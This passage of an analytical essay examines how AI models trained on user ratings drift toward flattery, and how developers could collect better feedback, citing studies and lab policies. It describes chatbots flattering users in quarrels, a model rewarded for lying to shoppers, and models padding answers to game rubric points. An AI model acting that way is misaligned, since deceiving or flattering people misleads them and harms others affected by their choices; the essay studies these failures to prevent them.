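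An AI can't get around this by studying what Helen does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behavior alone doesn't reveal which of a person's choices are mistakes. Even the absurd theory that Helen always does the opposite of what she wants can fit everything she has done. Inferring her real preferences from her choices therefore requires assumptions about how people make mistakes.

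These objections are serious for any theory that requires Helen to know everything, but they matter much less when the problem is one missing fact. Ron only needs to learn which drug works, not imagine every possible life. Someone can tell Helen who wrote the condolences, or let her hear her friend's side of the quarrel, and then ask her again what she prefers.

### Sour grapes

Facts may not help if Helen has come, without noticing, to want only what she can get. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. In *Sour grapes*, he named the problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Going by the fox's preferences, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm, but he has those preferences only because he can't reach the grapes, so they are a strange justification for keeping him away.

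Adaptive preferences are easy to confuse with the results of learning. Elster imagines a farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, he should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If he has only got used to his surroundings, his preference will reverse as he gets used to the country again. Elster admits that a lasting preference isn't a perfect sign of learning, because addiction can also be hard to reverse. A better sign is whether the person knows she has an alternative, because if she still wants the thing when she is free to do without it, her preference isn't merely a result of having no choice.

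By that test, a widower who says he would rather talk to a chatbot than to anyone else may be expressing sour grapes if he has nobody to call. If his neighbors start inviting him to dinner and he still prefers the chatbot, sour grapes seems a much less likely explanation.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum found more serious cases in India. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less money than men earned for easier work, and who didn't complain because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. She proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as staying healthy and having ties to other people. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, also criticizes preference autonomy and wants a way to compare people's lives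 that doesn't depend on how they feel about them.

One worry is that Nussbaum's list lets outsiders overrule the people it is supposed to help. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. The widower should be able to have friends, but he may stay at home if he prefers. This answers much of the worry, although someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

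An adaptive preference may also be well worth satisfying while someone's options are limited. Taking away the widower's chatbot wouldn't give him a friend. He needs more options, though they may not make him more satisfied. Elster makes this point with the Industrial Revolution, which could have raised people's hopes faster than their incomes, leaving them more frustrated than their grandparents but still unwilling to go back. Similarly, a widower who starts going out again may find that he now minds the evenings when nobody calls.

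### Ratings as evidence about a good assistant

All these theories are about which preferences to satisfy, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. People don't have a complete ranking of possible replies in mind. When asked, they construct a preference from reasons and values, such as honesty or kindness, and sometimes they have no settled way of trading one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep training on scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs, and would hold a general assistant to the standards of a good assistant.

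Ratings can still be good evidence about whether an AI meets those standards. A pharmacist's customers are the best judges of whether she explained the tablets clearly and treated them with respect, but they can't tell whether she gave them the right dose. Similarly, Helen's rating of a reply about her quarrel is good evidence of whether it was clear and kind, but poor evidence of whether she should follow its advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current practice confuses people's judgments about a particular standard with their overall preferences.

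But someone has to choose the standards. At present the company selling the assistant mostly does, and it has its own reasons for wanting users to come back. Experts may do no better. A rule against stock phrases would impose the taste of writing programs on millions of people who like familiar phrases, as Bourdieu would have expected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the standards. That is fairer than letting a company decide, but people negotiate for what they want, so the standards would still depend on preferences. Negotiations also tend to favor people who are articulate and have time and money.

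This is the strongest objection to their proposal, but it also applies to training on preferences. A developer who collects ratings has already chosen whom to ask, what to ask them and how much each answer counts. The share of experts on a panel, for example, can determine which style the model uses, so whoever sets that share sets a standard for good writing without having to state it. People can at least read a written standard and object to it.

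Helen has more say over her own evenings when she makes each choice herself than when she is one of millions of people negotiating standards. This advantage of relying on preferences is a reason to limit the standards to what the role requires. For example, a pharmacist has to get the dose right, but she can let customers pick the flavor of their cough syrup.

### Four tests

These theories disagree about a lot, but each describes a way in which a preference can let down the person who has it. Four tests follow from them:

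| Test | What to ask about Helen's preference | Who gives a reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does it survive learning the facts that bear on it? | Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton |
| Wider comparison | Does it survive getting to know good alternatives, including any that used to be out of reach? | Hume, Mill and Elster |
| Time | Does it survive after the novelty has gone? | Hume |
| Interests | Does satisfying it serve her interests? | Nussbaum, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |

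Helen is still the judge in the first three tests, so they are consistent with preference autonomy. The last may need someone else's judgment, and the theories conflict on that point. A preference can fail a test and still have value, just as new jokes are worth telling even though most jokes fail the test of time.

### Poems read for pleasure

The main thing Helen wants from a poem at bedtime is to enjoy it, and she is the authority on whether she did.

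The information test depends on which facts are relevant. Porter and Machery's readers gave lower scores to poems they thought were by AI. Hume would tell Helen to ignore the author, and she can do that unless she was reading the poem as someone's testimony. What she notices in the text matters more. If someone points out that "And felt the world amass" makes no sense, she may not be able to enjoy the line again, or she may say that she likes the sound and doesn't care. Porter and Machery didn't test how readers respond when such flaws are pointed out.

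The evidence on wider comparison is mixed. Trained writers mostly rejected the prompted AI passages, but many of Richards's students still preferred the sentimental chaplain's poem to Donne's after a week with the poems. The poetry experiments were too short to show whether readers' preferences would last.

Even if Helen's preference fails all three tests, she has lost very little. She has spent some pleasant half hours on verse she will outgrow, when reading Dickinson might have been better. With so little at stake, Harsanyi's principle should take priority, and a model that writes poems for her should write the kind she likes. Hume, Mill and Levinson give a reason for the model to show her something harder now and then, since she might enjoy it more and can always say no.

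A model that had almost stopped writing anything but neat quatrains would be harder to defend. Helen couldn't compare them with other kinds of poem if she never saw any, and her liking for them would start to look like a result of having no alternative. Her enjoyment is also a weaker guide to what the model should write if she has joined a class to improve her own writing. She is then asking to be taught, and a good teacher doesn't choose every poem by how much the class will like it.

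### Comfort

Helen can tell whether a condolence note made her feel better, but not whether anybody was sorry for her loss. Her rating of the note is therefore better evidence that she got what she wanted if she wanted comfort than if she wanted someone's sympathy.

When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told readers who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers halved but didn't disappear. So people can prefer an AI's wording even when they know the most relevant fact about it, that an AI wrote it. A wish for someone to care is different, because an informed person knows that wording can't satisfy it. Most of Wenger and colleagues' participants chose to hear from a human even though they rated the AI's replies higher. A person who only wants help putting her grief into words is in no danger of ending up in Harsanyi's fool's paradise. But if she wants to matter to someone,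 a note that falsely gives her that impression doesn't give her what she wants, however much better she feels.

When Wenger and colleagues used better human replies, the AI's lead shrank but didn't vanish. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the lead of warm chatbots over reserved ones also shrank but didn't vanish during a month of use. Judged by people's emotional health, the warm chatbots served their interests about as well as the reserved ones did over that month.

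That record supports satisfying part of the preference. A developer has good reason to train for replies that show an accurate understanding of what someone has said, because people still value them when they know an AI wrote them. The developer has much less reason to train for "I was so sorry to hear about your father", because it works best on people who don't know that nobody felt sorry. If a lonely man has only a chatbot to talk to, he should have a good one, and a good one would also welcome his going to dinner with his neighbors instead, or at least do nothing to keep him from it.

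### Advice

Helen's rating of advice, unlike her rating of a poem, is mostly a prediction, and she can be wrong about it.

The tests that rely on her own judgment also work badly here. To pass the information test, she would need to know her friend's side of the quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies tend to leave that out. Telling her that an AI wrote the reply wouldn't help, because flattery affected their participants just as much when they knew its source. Comparing the replies wouldn't help either, because she has already read both and chosen the flattering one.

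She also can't rely on time to correct her opinion of a flattering reply, because the reply may leave her with a false belief that keeps her pleased with it. When Claude users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in a conversation, they rated it more favorably than average.

So for advice, we have to rely mostly on the interests test, and the evidence on it is worrying. People whose chatbot had taken their side were less willing to apologize or put things right. Helen's friend has interests too, and in Harsanyi's theory the friend's preferences count as much as Helen's. Preferences that come from malice don't count at all, so if Helen wants help humiliating her friend, her wish is excluded even if she has all the facts and has thought it over carefully.

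The hardest case is one in which Helen knows exactly what she is asking for. Suppose she tells the chatbot that she has had an awful day, that she knows it will flatter her, and that tonight she wants it to. Harsanyi considered a similar case, in which patients in great pain have to choose between strong drugs and a clear head. He would accept whatever each of them decides after careful thought. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness so that he could think. On Harsanyi's principle, the chatbot should give Helen the flattery she wants.

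A good assistant could give Helen most of what she wants. It could listen, be kind about the day she has had, and leave the apology until morning. But it shouldn't tell her that her friend was wrong if it has no grounds to think so. Helen may act on that tomorrow in a way that affects her friend, who hasn't agreed to any of this.

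## Collecting feedback that tracks more than first impressions

Even if Helen's liking for a flattering reply is poor evidence that she should follow it, a developer still needs feedback to train on. The developer can ask people for ratings later, give them more information before they rate, ask different people, or have them rewrite a reply instead of voting on it. All of these take more work than collecting a thumbs-up.

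Thumbs-up ratings can be a poor training signal even when the goal is an engaging chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team with that goal, which built models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation. The predictions agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model, but the team found them unsuitable for direct training. Users often ignored the buttons when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the scores favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good-nights are common. Some kinds of conversation also get more thumbs-up than others, so a reward model could predict the ratings well by recognizing a romantic role-play, without judging the reply. The team now uses these predictions only as extra scores when ranking several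 candidate answers.

### Asking again later

The simplest change is to have people rate the same reply twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this. After a user talks with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, including travel and job applications, BITE prompts them to rate qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. It then monitors their Gmail for an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a chat about holidays. When one arrives, BITE shows the old conversation and prompts the user to rate it again.

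Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Another raised the scores for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject.

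This evidence is thin. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities in the published comparison (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time if nothing had really changed. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the study had only eight participants, so the changes may reflect the habits of a few people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also did not train a model on these ratings, so the study shows that people revise their opinions but not whether a model would improve by learning from the revisions.

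Collecting second ratings required paying participants up to $100 each, or at most about $11 per pair of ratings, and letting software read their email. The software kept their browsing history on their own computers unless they agreed to share it. The method also misses many conversations, such as those about a quarrel with a friend, which seldom leads to a confirmation email. Homework made up 69% of the conversations it captured. Repeated surveys can also change people's answers, and one participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm people. Waiting to ask for a second rating won't help if the flattering reply has convinced someone like Nora, who canceled on the morning of Jess's move, that Jess was a bad friend.

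### Rating after the facts are in

A developer can instead tell raters how the advice turned out before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots this way to advise shoppers. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which of three products has it. In ordinary training, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. Here, a second model first simulates what happens after the customer decides, and the rater sees the result before judging the conversation.

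Whether a customer rates a chatbot before or after she learns the result can change which chatbot she prefers. Suppose none of the three televisions is 8K. A truthful chatbot says so, and she buys nothing, which is worth 0 to her. An untruthful one makes her 90% sure that a television is 8K, and she buys it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so immediate ratings favor the lie. Once she knows the result, the lie is worth −1 to her, which is less than the 0 she would have gotten from the truth.

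The simulation needn't be perfect. If it wrongly shows an 8K picture 20% of the time, the lie's average score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it still loses. But the developer must keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulation, so that a more persuasive lie raises the customer's hopes without improving the simulated television.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on judgments from a larger model that stood in for customers. One version learned from immediate judgments and the other from judgments made with hindsight. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other:

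| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were practically tied on first impressions, so a developer relying on those impressions would have had no reason to choose the better one. The benefit also extended beyond shopping, though some of the gains were small. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the hindsight version scored 0.67, the other version 0.70 and the original model 0.69.

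But the shoppers had nothing at stake, and one fact about the product determined whether they had chosen well. Advice about people is harder to check. A developer could simulate what happens after Nora apologizes, but the simulation would depend on guesses about how Jess feels. If those guesses were consistently wrong, the chatbot would learn the same mistakes. For a quarrel, it may be better to have raters read both sides before they compare replies, though this takes longer and someone has to obtain the other side's account or write a believable one.

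A developer could also measure results instead of asking about satisfaction, such as whether a debt fell or two friends made up. These results arrive too late to be convenient for training. Advertisers have the same problem when a click today may lead to a purchase next month. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods for learning from past experiments which early signals predict later results, and for using those signals as substitutes. For Nora, an early signal might be whether she contacts Jess within a week.

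Such a substitute can stop predicting the real outcome once a model is trained on it. If people who send a message within a week usually make up, a chatbot rewarded when users send one may push everyone to do so, including people who would do better to wait. The developer would have to keep measuring the real outcome in some cases to check that the substitute still predicts it.

### Edits in place of votes

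An edit shows which words a reader objected to and what she would have written instead, while a vote between two poor paragraphs shows only which is less bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had improved, with about eight edits per paragraph. They counted every edited version as better than its original and used scores from 1 to 10 for both. They then used 1,000 of these pairs to train reward models to judge writing quality.

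They tested the models on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The table shows how often the best edit-trained model and two of OpenAI's general models agreed with the human verdict, where guessing would give 50%:

| What the judges had compared | Edit-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text with human text (experts) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long pieces by people and AI (experts) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
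| AI drafts and edited versions (experts) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Two human passages (experts) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| AI answers (crowd votes) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The average overstates how well the edit-trained model judges quality, because the first row mostly tests whether it can recognize AI text. Pangram, an AI detector, also scored 100% on that row but did little better than chance on pairs that didn't compare AI with human writing. Without that row, the edit-trained model averages about 68%. It still learned something about quality from only 1,000 pairs, since it did better than chance at comparing two human passages. GPT-4o scored 7.5% because it nearly always preferred the AI text, which is a warning to anyone who wants to save money by replacing experts with a general model. Newer models may be better judges, but a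 developer should check before relying on one.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then had another model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, and used the reward model to pick the best one. Nine professional writers ranked that version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The chosen version had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26, so most of the gain came from choosing well among the edits. A single expert agreed with the reward model's choice only 55% of the time when it scored two versions within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap was above three points. The writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked, so the whole check cost about $3,000.

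Ordinary users edit too, in effect, when they ask for something shorter or less formal. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats these follow-up messages as evidence of what each user wants. It assumes that, on average, a user is more satisfied with the reply after a correction than with the one before it. Any one message may mislead, because the model may misunderstand it or the user may be moving on to the next part of the task, so UPSHIFT looks for what many of a user's corrections have in common.

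This feedback is free and personal, but it has the same weakness as votes when people correct a reply because it was unwelcome. If Nora answers the challenging reply with "can you be more supportive?", she tells the chatbot what she wants, but not whether she should apologize.

### Experts and their rubrics

Experts can also write down what a good reply must contain before anyone sees one. HealthBench, a medical test for AI models that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each rubric has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a record of whether the reply met the criterion.

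In an invented case, a woman writes that her father has had chest pain for an hour and blames his lunch. The physicians' rubric gives 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance now, 2 for acknowledging her worry, and −8 for suggesting that it is probably indigestion. A kind reply that acknowledges her worry, tells her not to panic and blames the lunch scores −6, while a curt one that tells her to call an ambulance scores 10. She might well prefer the kind reply when she first reads it, then change her mind that evening if her father turns out to have had a heart attack.

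Rubrics help when a reader likes an answer but can't tell that it is dangerous. Physicians have to spend time writing them, though a model can then check replies against them cheaply. Rubrics also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. A model trained on a rubric made up mostly of positive points may learn to mention everything, since an extra paragraph can earn points and rarely loses any. A developer can subtract points for padding, but someone has to decide what counts as padding.

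The usual objection to expert rubrics is that they impose a taste. Another experiment by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, in the same paper, shows how easily this can happen. To teach their reward model about better human prose, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5, which they call a design decision. The retrained model then gave other passages by award-winning authors a median of 8.9. That result partly reflects the prose itself and partly the scores they chose for the training paragraphs.

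Expert panels can also be narrow. The 28 experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and 27 had studied or were studying for an MFA. If they dislike a phrase, the reason may be the phrase itself or a taste they learned in their programs.

The objection is much weaker against the chest-pain rubric, because the 10 points reflect what happens to patients who wait. Nobody can offer similar evidence against a stock phrase. A developer can therefore let expert criteria overrule users where evidence about outcomes supports those criteria, and leave warmth, length, rhyme and similar matters to users. Some criteria, such as "Doesn't give false reassurance", fall between the two. This one looks like a safety rule, but physicians may disagree about how much hope is justified, and a developer should record their disagreement instead of averaging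 it away.

### Many replies and different readers

None of these methods catches repetition if raters see only one reply at a time. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample, psychology graduates used an average of 5.49 different tactics in each consoling reply and GPT-4 Turbo used 5.50, so individual replies were about equally varied. Raters would have to compare many replies to notice that most of GPT-4 Turbo's follow one template.

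Annotators should therefore rate sets of replies. A developer could show them twenty replies that one user would receive in a month from each of two models, and ask which set they would rather have. This takes twenty times as much reading per verdict. A method that needs less reading is to generate ten drafts of each reply, keep those that score nearly as well as the best, and send the one least like the replies the user recently received. The developer should check quality before rewarding difference, because otherwise a model could vary its replies by leaving out sympathy when someone needs it, or by inventing a bereavement of its own. The developer also shouldn't penalize one known template forever, because the pattern to watch for may change with each model. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in almost every reply and GPT-4o in only 55%, though they were answering different posts.

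When groups of readers disagree, pooling their votes can produce a style that one group dislikes, and the group with more votes usually wins. A developer can instead train one reward model for each group and let users choose. In the last row of crowd votes in the edit study's table, a model that had learned expert taste predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance, which suggests that separate models might be worthwhile. A thousand edited pairs were enough to train that model, so a second or third needn't be prohibitively expensive.

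Separate models help only if the people in each group have similar preferences. Experts in creative writing do, but general readers agreed with each other barely more than chance, so a model of "the general reader" would poorly predict what any one of them likes. Letting people pick a group can also keep them in it. Helen might choose a model that writes easy verse and never see the poem that would have changed her mind. It would also be wrong to divide users this way over facts or quarrels, because a model for people who like agreement would agree with them regardless of who was right.

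### What the laboratories say and what they measure

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company intends to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The default behaviors include avoiding sycophancy. Users can freely change the model's tone, but it should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed, so that it doesn't become less truthful as a conversation grows friendlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises and what relationships with teenagers are appropriate.

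In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an OpenAI employee writing as reservoirsamples says that ChatGPT should be warm without seeking emotional bonds or implying that it has an inner life.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The document gives nearly as much weight to avoiding paternalism, and it lists moralizing among the things people find disrespectful.

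The Model Spec describes aims that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of the models. Training can also teach behavior that the Model Spec forbids, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

AI companies have published some measurements of sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to detect it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The criteria included whether Claude would push back and whether its praise was proportionate to the merit of the idea. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The higher rate for relationships is concerning because that is where a flattering answer can most easily hurt someone else.

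OpenAI tests for what it calls emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said a change to GPT-5 in October 2025 had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. Without knowing the starting rate, we can't tell whether they fell from 10% to 3% of responses, say, or from 1% to 0.3%.

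Both companies measured replies against standards they had chosen themselves. Neither figure shows whether users apologized when they should have or called a friend.

### A release test for an emotional-support assistant

Suppose a company wants to replace its emotional-support assistant with a warmer version that users prefer in blind comparisons. It recruits 2,400 adults and refers anyone in crisis to human help. It randomly assigns 800 people each to the current version, the new version and a journaling app, which they can use as much as they like for eight weeks. Volunteers shouldn't be hard to find, since a third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

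The company writes down in advance what would stop the release:

| Who judges | When | What they judge | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | After each conversation, and again in week 8 | How much they like the replies and find them helpful | Nothing |
| Users | At the start, in week 8 and in week 12 | Loneliness and contact with other people | The new version may be worse than the current one by more than 0.1 standard deviations |
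| Users | Weekly | Liking, and sadness at losing access | Clearly more people want the new version more while liking it less |
| Clinicians who don't know which version wrote what | Before the trial | Replies to 200 difficult conversations | A missed emergency |
| Readers who know both sides | Before the trial | Replies to 200 quarrels in which the user was at fault | The new version takes the user's side more often |

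Some of the difficult conversations should begin halfway through, after an earlier model has already handled them badly, because a model that does well from a fresh start may still continue earlier mistakes. In Anthropic's test of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 only 36%.

High ratings can't make up for a failure in any other row, because the company already knows that people like the new version and is testing whether it harms them in some way.

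Reliance doesn't count as a failure in this test either. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance, out of 100, than those who discussed policy in the first week, and 10 points higher by the fourth. The difference could reflect dependence or good advice. The company would therefore ask people again in week 12, a month after taking the assistants away, whether they were glad to have relied on them as much as they did. This is a rough version of Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection, and the assistant would no longer be there to influence the answer.

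Suppose the new version raises liking by 8 points, but its users end up 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than the current version's users (95% interval −0.02 to 0.12). Under the rule in the table, the company can't release it, because the data can't exclude a harm larger than 0.1. Many researchers would report no significant difference, and a company in a hurry would release the new version, but the rule requires the company to show that it is safe enough.

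Testing more people addresses the objection that loneliness is too noisy to use here. People lose jobs and fall in love during those eight weeks, and the assistant has little to do with either. But these chance events affect both groups alike, and their effects average out in larger groups. If people's loneliness at the start accounts for half of the variation at the end, a new version that makes no difference would pass this row about 80% of the time with 800 people per version, and about 98% of the time with 1,600. By contrast, a million more immediate ratings of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots would have measured the near-tie very precisely but still not shown which one misled its customers.

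Two parts of the objection are right. If the loneliest users drop out, a larger sample won't help, so the company has to keep following people who stop using the assistant. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished. And after eight weeks and hundreds of messages, nobody can say which reply made someone lonelier. The company can use the trial to decide whether to release a version, but the trial is almost no help in scoring the next reply. The company still needs quick judgments for that, and it can use the trial to learn which of them to trust. If clinicians' scores predict who is less lonely in week 12 and users' ratings don't, the company should give the clinicians' scores more weight when it trains the next version.
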